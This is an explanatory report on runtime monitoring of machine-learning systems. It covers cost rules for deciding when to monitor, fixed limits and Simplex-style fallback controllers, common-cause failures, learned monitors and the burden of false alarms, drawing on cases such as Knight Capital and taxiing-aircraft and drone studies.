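The calculation leaves out the cost of building the monitor, which adds more to each output when volume is low. Suppose the monitor costs €500,000 to build and the owner wants to recover that within a year. At two million outputs a day, this adds less than a tenth of a cent to each output and raises the break-even point to about €350. At 2,000 outputs a day, it adds 68 cents, and the break-even point is about €86,000. Cost is therefore a much better reason for leaving monitoring out at a small firm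 that would have to build its own monitor than at a payment network.

The rule depends on the error probability, which owners who have never monitored their outputs usually have to guess. If the true figure is one in 10,000 instead of one in 100,000, the break-even point in the original example falls from €262.50 to about €26, and an owner whose errors each cause €100 of harm would be wrong to leave the monitor out. Owners can test their guess by having reviewers check a sample. By the rule of three, if reviewers read 30,000 outputs and find no errors, the rate is probably below one in 10,000. At ten seconds per output, the review takes about 83 hours, and paying for that time is a small expense next to a daily loss of thousands of euros.

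Owners can also get the harm wrong by counting only their own losses. A shop may lose €5 of profit when its fraud model refuses a good card, while the customer misses a train and loses €100. If the shop counts only its €5, it will conclude that a monitor isn't worth having, even when the monitor would save customers more than it costs. Using the average harm per error can mislead owners as well. If 999 errors in 1,000 do no harm and one does €1 million of harm, the average is €1,000, but a monitor that catches 80 per cent of errors and always misses the harmful kind prevents none of that harm.

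#### Monitoring only where it matters most

Owners can monitor selectively. Coleman and Pencina (2025), in *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, a paper for the Paragon Health Institute in the United States, argue for concentrating surveillance on the medical devices that need it. They worry that broad rules would delay lifesaving devices and raise the cost of harmless ones. High costs would also give rich hospitals an advantage over poor ones in buying AI. They expect hospitals not to carry out surveillance that is too expensive or takes too much staff time.

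Their proposal singles out devices that are unpredictable and also carry a medium or high risk of harming patients. By "unpredictable" they mean that a device may give different outputs for identical inputs, either straight away or after some time. Other devices would stay under the ordinary safety procedures. The devices they single out would get one of two kinds of surveillance:

- **Periodic revalidation** is for devices whose basic design is predictable but whose outputs may shift as they take in new data. The manufacturer's original test data would serve again at intervals, to check that the results are still acceptable. The intervals grow longer if the device proves stable.
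- **Performance monitoring** is for devices whose unpredictability is built in. Hospitals would collect wrong outputs, safety events and signs of decline from their patient-record systems, including malfunctions that hurt nobody.

Hospitals that use the same device would pool summary results in a shared registry, so that an unusual result at one hospital stands out.

Targeting by harm is sensible and agrees with the cost rule, in which harm per error has a large effect on the answer. Unpredictability is a less reliable guide. A frozen model that always gives the same output for the same scan is predictable by this definition, even if the hospital buys a new scanner and the model starts to misread its images. Repeating the original tests wouldn't reveal the problem, because a frozen model gets the same score every time. Coleman and Pencina do allow hospitals to add their own data to the tests,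 and that data could reveal a frozen model's loss of accuracy.

The proposal is an argument for spending a limited budget where patients have most to lose, so it gives little support to an owner who wants no monitoring at all. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues recommend something similar within a single system. Monitoring every requirement at every point would take a lot of computing power, so they advise developers to work out where each kind of failure could arise and put monitors there. For example, an input that is unlikely to contain private data doesn't need a privacy monitor.

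### Nobody knows the right answer yet

The ground truth is usually unavailable when a real-time system produces an output, so a monitor may seem to have nothing to check the output against. This argument applies to every real-time system, however dangerous, and no amount of money or computing power can overcome it.

A monitor can often tell that an output is wrong without knowing what the right output would be. Suppose a patient tells a doctor through a translation system that she takes 50 milligrams of a drug, and the system says "15 milligrams". A program that compares the numbers in the two sentences can catch the mistake without understanding either language. The program can't tell whether the rest of the translation is correct.

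Every correct output should be plausible, but many plausible outputs are wrong. If the plausibility test is sound, an implausible output is therefore almost certainly an error, but the test will miss errors that look plausible. The cost rule can account for these misses. If the plausibility check in the euro example catches only 40 per cent of errors instead of 80, and nothing else changes, the break-even point doubles to €525, but the check may still be well worth having.

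In the Tempe recordings, for example, the driving system classified the same woman as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle within three seconds. Objects don't change from one into another, so at least some of those outputs had to be wrong. A program could have detected that without knowing what the object was, and the car could have slowed down while there was still time. Uber's system instead treated each new classification as a new object and discarded its record of how the woman had been moving. The company later changed the software to keep that record.

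A monitor can also estimate whether an input resembles the training data. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues describe methods that do this using the model's internal representation of the input. If a camera model was trained only on pictures of clear roads, a foggy picture should stand out, and the monitor can warn that the model is likely to do worse. Developers can test such a monitor by altering ordinary pictures and counting how many of the altered ones it flags, which is much easier than finding the right answer for every possible road.

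Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues acknowledge that researchers don't yet fully understand how well these methods work. The National Academies add that a detector for unfamiliar inputs depends on the training data having varied in all the important ways in which new situations will differ, and that nobody can check this before release. For example, a monitor trained on pictures with different amounts of rain may not react to smoke.

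Some outputs are also hard to check for plausibility. A fraud score of 0.2, for example, is as plausible as one of 0.7. The owner can check that two almost identical payments get similar scores, but if thieves learn to make their payments look ordinary, both scores will be wrongly low. Solozobov's indicators missed this kind of change, so the bank may learn of it only when customers dispute the charges.

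## Checking each output with an independent system

A second system, known as a redundant check, can often check an output when no person could do so in time. It has to meet the same deadline, but it can often respond within milliseconds.

The simplest check compares an output with a fixed limit. Others compare it with what is physically possible, with earlier outputs or with another sensor's readings, and the most complex can take control away from the model. Owners should start with the simplest, because engineers can test a ten-line rule far more thoroughly than a neural network.

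### Fixed limits

A carmaker can program the steering to block any command that would accelerate the car sideways at more than 3 metres per second squared, whatever the camera model has detected. The limit works even if nobody knows why the model is wrong, but it doesn't stop wrong commands that fall below it. A command just below the limit moves the car about 1.5 metres sideways in the first second, which is enough to leave the lane. When engineers choose a limit, they should consider how much harm an output just within it could do.

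Trading firms have to use automatic limits because their algorithms send orders faster than anyone can read them. The EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires controls that block or cancel an order if its price, value or volume is outside the firm's limits. Another control disables a trading strategy after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated staff member turns it back on. Staff also monitor trading in real time, with alerts that must appear within five seconds. The firm also needs a kill function that can cancel all its unexecuted orders at once. These rules apply whether or not the algorithms use machine learning.

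On 1 August 2012, the American firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes because of a fault in ordinary software. According to a 2013 order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, a technician had copied new code to only seven of the firm's eight servers. An old function on the eighth started up and kept sending orders because it no longer registered when a customer's order was complete. While processing 212 customer orders, the system made more than 4 million trades, or about 1,500 a second.

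Before the market opened, the system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error, but nobody acted on them. The firm's main risk-monitoring tool relied on people watching it and raised no automatic alerts. Engineers then made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Even if an alert had come after five seconds, the system would already have made about 7,400 trades.

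A limit on the size of each order would probably not have stopped the losses, because the average trade was only about 100 shares. Checking the total shares bought against the customer's order would have worked much better. If a customer orders 500 shares and the system has already bought 500, a program can block the next purchase without any information about the market or the faulty code.

### Physics, earlier outputs and other sensors

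The running total compares the system's outputs with the customer's request. Engineers can also check outputs against the laws of physics. Suppose a camera model reports a pedestrian's position ten times a second. Even a sprinter covers only about a metre in a tenth of a second, so if the position jumps by four metres between reports, at least one of the two is wrong. The check can't determine which one, so the response has to be safe in either case, and slowing down usually is.

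A check that reacts to every brief error may interrupt the system constantly. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, by He, Schumann and Yu, addresses this problem in a simulated aircraft that steers itself along a runway. A neural network uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error, the angle between its direction and the line. The steering software can correct for brief errors in these estimates, so the monitor tolerates them. It raises an alarm if a heading error of more than 10 degrees lasts more than 10 seconds.

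Comparing an output with earlier ones doesn't reveal a constant error. If the network always places the aircraft three metres too far to the left, each estimate agrees with the one before. A second sensor can reveal the error, especially if it works on a different principle. Dirt on a camera lens, for example, doesn't affect a satellite receiver.

When two sensors disagree, the system needs a rule for how to respond. Suppose a car's camera misses 1 obstacle in 100, its laser scanner misses 1 in 50, and their errors are independent. If the car brakes when either sensor detects an obstacle, it misses only 1 in 5,000, but it brakes for every false alarm from either sensor. If it brakes only when both detect one, it brakes for fewer false alarms but misses about 3 obstacles in 100, about three times as many as with the camera alone.

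### A simpler controller that takes over

A moving vehicle still needs something to steer it after a check has rejected the model's output. Runtime assurance solves this by pairing a model that engineers can't fully verify with a simpler controller that they can. Engineers also call this the Simplex pattern, and the standards organisation ASTM describes a version for aircraft in its standard F3269. He and Schumann, in *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, apply it to the taxiing aircraft. Their design has four parts:

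- The neural network estimates the aircraft's position and heading.
- A monitor, written as conventional software and certified separately, checks whether the network is working well enough.
- A fallback can do the network's job safely, although perhaps more slowly or with other restrictions.
- A switch normally passes on the network's outputs, but uses the fallback's when the monitor finds a problem.

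#### What to watch

The monitor receives the network's outputs along with data about the aircraft. It can also use especially reliable information, such as a pilot's commands or readings from a redundant sensor. It never has the ground truth, so it can only test whether the outputs satisfy the rules engineers have given it.

The monitor also has to detect late outputs. Biondi, Nesti and colleagues point out in *A Safe, Secure, and Predictable Software Architecture for Deep Learning* that neural networks sometimes take much longer than usual, especially when several share the same hardware. Their design includes a watchdog, a timer that triggers the fallback if an output misses its deadline.

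The check must also be able to stop a wrong command. In the design by Biondi and colleagues, only the protected part of the system, which contains the monitor and the fallback, can operate the actuators, such as brakes and steering motors. If the part with the neural networks crashes or an attacker takes it over, it can't bypass the check. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, similarly concludes that safety functions for a learned controller have to sit between the controller and the actuators.

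#### When to switch

ASTM F3269 leaves this decision to the designers. It gives only general guidance on thresholds and has no requirements on when or how to switch, as Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025) point out in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*.

Designers can work backwards from the harm. If the taxiing aircraft rolls at 5 metres per second with its heading 10 degrees off, it drifts sideways at about 0.87 metres per second.

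| Stage | Sideways drift |
|---|---|
| The heading error persists for 10 seconds | 8.7 m |
| The monitor runs its next check, up to 1 second later | 0.9 m |
| The aircraft brakes to a halt in 5 seconds | 2.2 m |
| Total | 11.8 m |

The ten-second rule is therefore safe only if the aircraft has about 12 metres of runway beside it when the drift begins. He and colleagues typically run their monitor once or ten times a second. Checking ten times a second would reduce the runway needed by less than a metre, whereas halving the ten-second wait would reduce it by more than four metres.

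If the limit is too strict, the fallback takes over when nothing is seriously wrong. He and colleagues simulated taxi runs from different starting positions and headings, and counted how many stayed within a given distance of the centreline. Almost none stayed within 30 feet (9 metres), about half within 40 feet, and all within 50 feet. A monitor with a 30-foot limit would have interrupted nearly every run. A 50-foot limit would have interrupted none, but it is acceptable only if the aircraft is still safely on the runway at that distance.

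#### How to reach a safe state

For the taxiing aircraft, He and colleagues suggest several fallbacks. The aircraft can navigate by dead reckoning, which estimates its position from its speed, direction and elapsed time, or it can stop and contact a remote operator. Dead reckoning gets less accurate over time, so it suits a short journey to a safe place better than a long taxi run.

The fallback has to start from wherever the network has left the aircraft, so engineers need to test it from bad positions, such as close to the runway edge and pointing outwards. A sudden change of command can also damage the aircraft, so He and Schumann's switch can phase out the old controller gradually.

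Biondi and colleagues propose an optional simulator that predicts where the network's commands will lead. An early prediction may let the fallback keep the vehicle running safely, whereas if the monitor detects a fault late, the fallback may only be able to stop the vehicle. The simulator needs a copy of the whole controller and an accurate model of the vehicle, so it adds a lot of computation and isn't possible everywhere.

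#### When to hand back control

If the network regains control as soon as its outputs are back within the limit, it may cross the limit again a moment later. Control could then switch back and forth repeatedly, which can make the vehicle unstable. Engineers prevent this by making the condition for returning control to the network stricter than the condition for taking it away. In the taxiing rule, for example, a heading error counts as large above 10 degrees but as corrected only at 8 degrees or less.

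Designers also have to decide whether the network should regain control. Torens and colleagues point out that if one failure disables the network permanently, a system that often leaves its intended conditions will rarely be available. The owner then needs a more reliable model, a better fallback or a narrower range of use. It seems reasonable to return control automatically after a known, temporary problem such as glare, but to have a person investigate an unexplained error first.

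### Looking for people on a landing pad

Torens and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center tested a "safe operation monitor" in flight. They imagined an air taxi that uses a camera and a neural network to look for people on its landing pad, and breaks off the landing if it finds any. For the test, they used a six-rotor drone as the air taxi and mannequins as the people.

The monitor checks whether the network is working in the conditions its designers chose. These include a height of 20 to 50 metres, a speed of up to 10 metres per second and a camera tilt of up to 10 degrees. If the drone leaves these conditions, the monitor marks the network's results as untrustworthy, even if they are correct. It checks inputs and flight conditions rather than the outputs themselves, so it doesn't need to detect whether anyone is on the pad.

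The team made twelve flights, some deliberately outside the limits, and recorded 6,993 images. They labelled the mannequins in 587 randomly chosen images and compared the labels with the network's detections.

| | All labelled images | Only images within the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Share of detections that were correct | 74% | 96% |
| Share of mannequins that the network found | 51% | 87% |

The improvement is large, but an air taxi that rarely broke the limits would gain less. Even within the limits, the network missed 13 per cent of the mannequins. It can process up to 15 images a second, so a hovering aircraft has many chances to find someone, but a person who blends into the ground in one image may do so in the next fifty as well.

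The team also stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate a blurred camera. Brightness, colour saturation and a measure of contrast hardly changed, so they would not have revealed the problem. A measure of the number of sharp edges was at most 0.01 in the blurred images and at least 0.1 in the others, so a simple threshold could separate the two groups. A check that needs little computation can therefore detect this particular fault, although slighter blur would be harder to detect.

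The monitor was not connected to the autopilot. It showed its results to an operator on the ground, and the design relies on a pilot who sees the camera image and can take over. The aircraft would have to break off the approach by itself to protect a landing in which the pilot has no time to react.

### What Europe's aviation regulator expects

In its position for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, the EU's aviation regulator, EASA (2026), wants developers to provide more evidence, including performance monitoring, when the safety risk is higher and when people rely more heavily on the AI. EASA also warns that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

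EASA's guidance of March 2024 sets out more detailed objectives in a chapter on safety risk mitigation. Torens and colleagues report that EASA asks developers to design systems that can monitor whether their inputs are within the intended conditions, whether their outputs are within performance limits, and whether the outputs reach a specified level of confidence. Systems should also record the data needed to explain their behaviour later. Developers then decide whether the remaining risk calls for an extra layer of protection. One method EASA anticipates is to disable the AI component and let a conventional system take over, much as in runtime assurance.

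The rules are still unfinished. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) describes them as the first part of a two-stage proposal. In June 2026 EASA (2026) published draft guidance that also covers advanced automation, in which the human user may be remote or absent. The comment period closed on 12 August. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) says that regulators have not yet specified which tools and methods developers should use to define a model's operating conditions.

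An independent check can also reduce what a developer has to prove about the AI itself. According to EASA's conference paper, an AI tool used by an approved aviation organisation may not need qualification (a formal process for showing that it is fit for its purpose) if its outputs are fully and independently verified. If people rely on an output for safety without that verification, the tool needs qualification to a level that matches the risk.

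### How independent is the check?

A redundant check adds little if it fails whenever the main system does. Suppose the main system fails dangerously with probability *p*, and the check misses a share *m* of those failures. If the two are fully independent, the remaining risk is *p* × *m*. But a share *b* of the failures may have a common cause that defeats both systems, such as a power cut or fog that blinds both sensors. The check misses all of these, and a share *m* of the rest:

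> remaining risk = p × [(1 − b) × m + b]

With *p* = 0.0001, *m* = 0.01 and *b* = 0.05, the remaining risk is about 0.000006, six times the figure under full independence. Here are the results for a system with two million outputs a day:

| Check | Dangerous failures that get through each day |
|---|---|
| None | 200 |
| Misses 1%, no common causes | 2 |
| Misses 1%, 5% common causes | 11.9 |
| Misses 0.1%, 5% common causes | 10.2 |
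| Misses 1%, 2.5% common causes | 7.0 |

Making the check ten times more accurate prevents fewer than two further failures a day, while halving the causes of failure common to both systems prevents about five. The owner should therefore look for anything the two systems share, such as a sensor, a power supply, a computer or a mistaken requirement. In the drone tests, the network and its monitor ran on the same onboard computer. Torens and colleagues acknowledge that certification requires independent hardware, which their experiment did not include.

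Even when different people write the two programs, both can fail on the same inputs more often than they would by chance. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which students at two American universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program that used simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. When each version was run on a million test cases, 23 were correct more than 99.9 per cent of the time, including six that never failed. Yet at least two versions failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as would be expected if the versions failed independently.

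Different programmers made mistakes on the same cases because some cases were harder than others, not because they had copied one another. All 27 versions did the same job from the same inputs, so the experiment doesn't provide a value of *b* for a check with a simpler job and its own sensor. But it does show that owners can't assume *b* is zero just because two teams worked separately.

An owner can estimate the combined effect of *m* and *b* without separating them. Engineers collect the main system's dangerous failures from testing and count how many the check misses. If it misses 12 out of 200, the figure in square brackets is about 0.06. Testing the check only on artificial errors could make this figure much too low, because those errors may lack the causes that make both systems fail.

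The estimate also goes out of date when the main system changes. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, trained a neural network to drive a simulated car and saved five versions of it. They paired each version with the same monitor, which used a laser scanner and conventional software to brake before a collision. In heavier traffic, the second and fifth versions had these results:

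| | Second version | Fifth version |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per kilometre without the monitor | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Share of crashes that the monitor prevented | 75% | 60% |
| Crashes per kilometre with the monitor | 0.17 | 0.20 |

The fifth version had 26 per cent fewer crashes by itself, but 18 per cent more with the monitor. The extra training had mostly removed errors that the monitor was good at catching, so a larger share of the remaining errors were too hard for it to detect.

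Terrosi and colleagues used a very immature simulated car and don't expect their figures to apply to real ones. Every version was safer with the monitor than without it, but the results are a reason to test the car and monitor together after every update. If the engineers had assumed that the monitor would remain as effective for the fifth version as for the second, they would have underestimated the crash rate by 39 per cent, averaged over all traffic conditions.

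### Delay and new faults

A check takes time, and some systems can tolerate little delay. If a check delays a table saw's response by 20 milliseconds, a slipping hand can travel up to 4 centimetres further towards the blade.

An independent check adds its running time to the delay only if it must approve an output before the output takes effect. If it can only trigger the safe state, it can run alongside the main system without slowing it. For example, a second detector for hands that could drop the blade itself would not slow down the first. The check can also require little extra computing. He and Schumann describe the resources that their monitor and switch need as minimal compared with those of the neural network.

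A more serious objection is that the check can also cause accidents. It may brake when there is no hazard, or its switch may jam. With the probabilities in the independence example, the check prevents about 94 dangerous failures per million outputs. Suppose it also triggers the safe state by mistake 1,000 times per million outputs. If one mistaken trigger in 100 causes an accident, the check causes 10 accidents and is still well worth having, but if one in 10 does, it causes 100 and the system is safer without it.

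Terrosi and colleagues left such accidents out of their simulation, so their monitor could only help. They note that a more skilful controller could make them more likely by learning bold manoeuvres that trigger the monitor.

An attacker can also exploit a check. Torens and colleagues consider what would happen if air taxis repeatedly detected people who weren't there. One aborted landing does no harm if the aircraft can go elsewhere, but false detections at several landing pads at once could leave it with nowhere to land.

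Engineers can limit these dangers by keeping the check simple, testing the safe state as thoroughly as the main function, and deciding in advance what happens if the check stops working. A saw might drop its blade. A payment network might keep running for a few minutes with a lower payment limit while someone restarts the check.

### Tasks with no simple rule or safe state

Some outputs have no simple rule to check against. The National Academies ask how anyone would specify that there is a car in an image. Engineers can describe a car in words, but they can't write a short formula that identifies one from millions of pixels, and if they had a rule that reliably recognised cars, they wouldn't need the neural network.

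However, the check may not need to answer the same question as the AI system. The monitor in the driving simulation measured only whether something was in the way and whether the car could still stop, which is much easier than identifying cars or pedestrians. Similarly, a program that can't judge whether a fraud score is right can still limit how much money leaves one account in an hour.

An independent system can also check operating conditions. The National Academies give the example of a driving system that should work only on motorways, in daylight and in good weather. Satellite positioning can show whether the car is on a motorway, but recognising fog may require a camera and another learned model, which will also make errors.

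A safe state can also be hard to find. An air taxi can't switch off its motors above a city, and it can hover only until its battery runs low. It may still have several moderately safe responses, such as waiting, asking a pilot for help or flying to another landing pad. The National Academies similarly recommend that a car that can't identify an object 100 metres ahead slow down as it approaches. This gives the cameras a better view and leaves more time to stop.

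The fallback can be simpler than the neural network because it only has to work long enough to reach safety. A controller that can't drive across a city may still be able to stop a car at the side of the road.

For some outputs, neither a rule nor a fallback covers the most important errors. A live translation system has a reasonably safe fallback, since it can display the original words or ask the speaker to repeat a sentence, but no short rule can determine whether a fluent translation has reversed the meaning of what a patient said. Biondi and colleagues consider the monitor probably the hardest part of their design, because one that is too cautious makes the neural network useless. They suggest that a small neural network might serve as the monitor, since detecting a wrong output may be much easier than producing a right one.

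## Monitors that are themselves learned, and second models as checkers

When nobody can write a rule that separates right outputs from wrong ones, as often happens in vision and speech, engineers can train a monitor on examples. Without access to the right answer, the monitor calculates a score that tends to be higher when the main model is wrong, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more errors but produces more false alarms.

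### How learned monitors calculate a warning

#### Unusual inputs

Some monitors look for inputs unlike the training data. The simplest ones measure a few properties of each picture, such as its brightness, and flag values that were rare in training. Others use an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a picture into a short code and rebuilds the picture from it. An autoencoder trained on the main model's training pictures rebuilds familiar scenes well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large difference between the original and the rebuilt picture triggers an alarm.

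Ferreira and colleagues warn that two networks trained on the same pictures may not learn the same features. The autoencoder may therefore rebuild a picture well even when the main model misreads it.

#### Uncertainty

Other monitors estimate how much the answer would change if the model were slightly different. Monte Carlo dropout runs the same picture through the network several times, switching off different random parts each time, and compares the answers. If nine runs out of ten detect a pedestrian, the answer is fairly stable, but if only five do, the car shouldn't rely on it. Engineers can also compare the answers of several separately trained models, known as an ensemble.

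If one run of a network takes 20 milliseconds, ten runs take 200 milliseconds on the same hardware, and a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels almost three metres in that time. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that methods with provably accurate estimates are too slow for real-time use. The faster approximations still need too much computation or are too unreliable for safety-critical systems, although this could change soon.

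#### Forecasts

A monitor can predict harm instead of errors. Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024) argue for this approach in *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, using the example of a car whose software mistakes a horse-drawn carriage for a lorry. The mistake doesn't matter if the car keeps a safe distance from the carriage.

They tested their monitor on another simulated aircraft that taxis by camera and has to stay within 5 metres of the centreline. The monitor uses the network's recent outputs, the aircraft's recent distances from the line, and conditions such as cloud cover to forecast a range of possible distances for the next three seconds. The researchers took three seconds as the minimum time a person needs to take over. The best of their four forecasting models needed about 2 milliseconds per forecast on a data-centre processor, but this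 was not measured on aircraft hardware.

The number of alarms depends on which part of the forecast range the monitor uses. When it used the middle of the range, the best model missed 729 violations of the 5-metre limit and raised 348 false alarms. With a very pessimistic forecast, it missed 17 violations but raised 4,026 false alarms.

This monitor needs a trustworthy measurement of the aircraft's distance from the line, for example from satellite positioning. With that measurement, an owner can already check the current position using a simple rule, and the forecast adds a few seconds of warning.

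#### Deliberately degraded data

Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, trained a monitor on pictures that they had spoiled on purpose. Their main model reads speed-limit signs, and the method has seven steps:

1. They chose two things that make signs hard to read, haze and blur, and wrote functions that add them to a picture.
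2. They applied five levels of haze and five of blur, in all 25 combinations, to 4,110 photographs of German signs.
3. They measured the main model's accuracy on each of the 25 sets. On the original photographs it was 98 per cent.
4. They labelled each set by that accuracy. Above 70 per cent, the car may drive normally. Between 40 and 70 per cent, it has to limit its top speed. Below 40 per cent, it has to stop or hand over to a person.
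5. They split the labelled pictures into 80 per cent for training and 20 per cent for testing.
6. They trained a second neural network to predict the label from the picture.
7. They tested this network, which chose the right label for 92 per cent of the pictures.

A big advantage of this monitor is that it works while the car is driving without anyone having to know what a real sign says, because it only estimates how bad the picture is.

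The 92 per cent is less impressive than it looks because 15 of the 25 sets had the "normal" label, so a monitor that always chose it would score 60 per cent. Versions of the same photograph could also appear in both the training and test pictures, which makes the test easier. Vardal and colleagues present the experiment as a first demonstration and say they still need to try more realistic examples.

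The labels also describe conditions rather than individual outputs. If the main model reads 75 per cent of the signs in a set correctly, every picture in that set is labelled normal, including the quarter that it misreads. The monitor can therefore be used to slow a car down in fog, but it can't detect when the car misreads a 30 sign as an 80.

### Three monitors for a landing aircraft

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) compares three kinds of monitor on one task. As an aircraft approaches an airport, a neural network has to draw a box around the runway in each camera picture, so that other software can work out the aircraft's position. The researchers trained the network on 6,410 computer-generated pictures of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 pictures of 79 others. An output was wrong if the network missed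 the runway, drew a box in the wrong place or drew an inaccurate box. A box was accurate enough if its overlap with the true box was at least 70 per cent of the total area the two covered.

Each monitor could reject a picture:

- The operating-conditions monitor uses the aircraft's position and attitude, which other sensors would supply. It checks whether the aircraft is on a normal approach, for example no more than 3 nautical miles from the runway and tilted sideways by no more than 10 degrees.
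- The unusual-input monitor measures a picture's brightness, colour saturation, number of edges and entropy (roughly, how varied its pixels are). It rejects the picture if any of these is more extreme than almost all the training pictures.
- The model-behaviour monitor looks at the numbers in the network's last layer before the output. Beforehand, software sorts the numbers from correct detections into groups and records the range of each group. The monitor rejects a detection whose numbers fall outside all these ranges.

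Dario and colleagues counted the errors each monitor caught (safety gain), the errors it missed (residual hazard) and the correct outputs it rejected (availability cost). The network got 202 of every 1,000 pictures wrong. The last column of the table, calculated from their figures, gives the number of errors a monitor would catch by rejecting the same number of pictures at random.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct outputs rejected | Errors caught at random |
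|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 46 | 156 | 159 | 41 |
| Unusual inputs | 41 | 161 | 150 | 39 |
| Model behaviour | 40 | 162 | 66 | 21 |
| All three | 97 | 105 | 311 | 82 |

Together the monitors caught almost half of the errors, but they also rejected 39 per cent of the correct outputs. The last column shows that the operating-conditions and unusual-input monitors did barely better than chance, while the model-behaviour monitor caught about twice as many errors as random rejection would.

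The three monitors together caught far more errors than any one of them, and Dario and colleagues conclude from this that they complement each other. But three monitors that rejected at random would show much the same gain when combined. The comparison with chance is also not an entirely fair test of the operating-conditions monitor, whose job is to keep the network within the conditions its designers approved, even when the network is correct outside them.

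In a second experiment, the researchers added brightness, fog, noise and two kinds of blur to the test pictures. With the strongest noise, the network got 816 of 1,000 pictures wrong. The unusual-input monitor caught all 816 by rejecting every picture, which is sensible when a camera is broken. The model-behaviour monitor caught only 47. It relies on numbers from inside the network, which the noise also disturbed, so the network and the monitor failed for the same reason.

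Dario and colleagues say that their monitors reject too many correct outputs for safety-critical use. They chose simple monitors to illustrate each kind and judged every picture separately, although an aircraft takes many as it lands. Better monitors may well exist, but published results are a poor guide to finding them. Ferreira and colleagues found conflicting results across the literature, and one study they cite got unsatisfactory results from several methods that had done well in their original papers. The owner of a model therefore has to test a monitor on that model's errors.

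### Unusual inputs and wrong outputs

The unusual-input monitor did so little on ordinary landing pictures because an unusual picture isn't necessarily one that the model gets wrong. The two can come apart in both directions:

| | The model is right | The model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | No alarm, correctly | No alarm, so a miss |
| Unusual input | False alarm | Alarm, correctly |

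With medium fog, for example, the runway network was still right on 739 of 1,000 pictures, but the unusual-input monitor rejected 587 of those. On the ordinary test pictures, the monitor missed 161 of the network's 202 errors, mostly because the pictures involved had normal brightness, colours and edges.

Sometimes an unusual input does guarantee an error. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a model that sorts everything in a street scene into fixed categories, none of which is "dog". If a dog crosses the road, any category the model assigns it will be wrong. A detector for unusual inputs is valuable here if it can recognise that the object is new, which takes more than measuring brightness.

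Some detectors use the model's own confidence to find unusual inputs. According to Ferreira and colleagues, these detectors have shown promise at detecting new kinds of object but seem to do worse at detecting the model's errors. A supplier may report that a monitor detects 95 per cent of unusual inputs without having measured how many wrong outputs it catches, so the owner should ask for that figure.

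### When errors are rare

The runway network was wrong on one picture in five. Most systems that people actually use are wrong far less often, which makes false alarms a bigger problem. Take a million outputs with 100 errors among them, and a monitor that catches 90 per cent of errors and wrongly flags 1 per cent of correct outputs:

> 100 × 0.9 = 90 real alarms
>
> 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999 false alarms
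>
> 90 ÷ 10,089 = 0.9 per cent of alarms are real

This monitor is much better than any in the landing study, yet only about one in 112 of its alarms is real. For half of its alarms to be real, it could wrongly flag no more than about one in 11,000 correct outputs.

Sharifi and colleagues found the same effect when they also had their monitor forecast whether the aircraft would point too far away from the centreline, which happened much less often than straying more than 5 metres from it. At the most pessimistic setting, the best model raised similar numbers of false alarms for the two limits, about 4,000 for distance and 4,800 for direction. But 92 per cent of the distance alarms were real, compared with 31 per cent of the direction alarms, mainly because direction violations were much rarer.

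Whether 9,999 false alarms are acceptable depends on what each one triggers. If each alarm makes a delivery robot slow down for two seconds, the robot spends about five and a half hours slowed down over a million outputs. That is a small delay for catching 90 errors that might have hurt someone. If each alarm makes a car on a motorway brake to a halt, and one unnecessary stop in 100 ends in a rear-end collision, the monitor causes about 100 collisions to catch 90 errors, and the owner would do better to switch it off.

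Vardal and colleagues warn that too many false alarms may lead people to do that, or to start ignoring the monitor's warnings. They suggest raising a warning only after several high-risk inputs. This works if false alarms come and go from one picture to the next, but not if a smear on the lens causes them all.

An owner can also send the flagged outputs to a slower, more careful check. If that check has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first check's, 81 real alarms and about 100 false ones remain, so 45 per cent are real. But the two checks together miss 19 errors, while the first alone misses 10.

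A person can do the careful check on outputs that can wait. At ten seconds each, reading the 10,089 flagged outputs takes 28 hours, while reading all one million would take almost 2,800 hours. So even a monitor whose alarms are 99 per cent false can make human review practical for held orders, though not for the outputs that control a moving car.

### A second model as the checker

Instead of training a monitor, an owner can have a second model do the same task as the first and compare the results, or have it review the first model's output. The second model can catch only errors that the two models don't share.

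Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, illustrate the limit with two detectors examining a picture of a person, a bicycle and a dog. Both detectors find the person, only one finds the bicycle and neither finds the dog, so no way of combining their outputs will find the dog.

#### How often models make the same mistake

Language models often make the same errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but a vote can't pick out that model when most of the others are wrong.

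Using better models may not reduce shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agreed more often when they were wrong. Using a different type of model does not guarantee different errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared two kinds of model that grade work against set criteria, and found that their errors were correlated.

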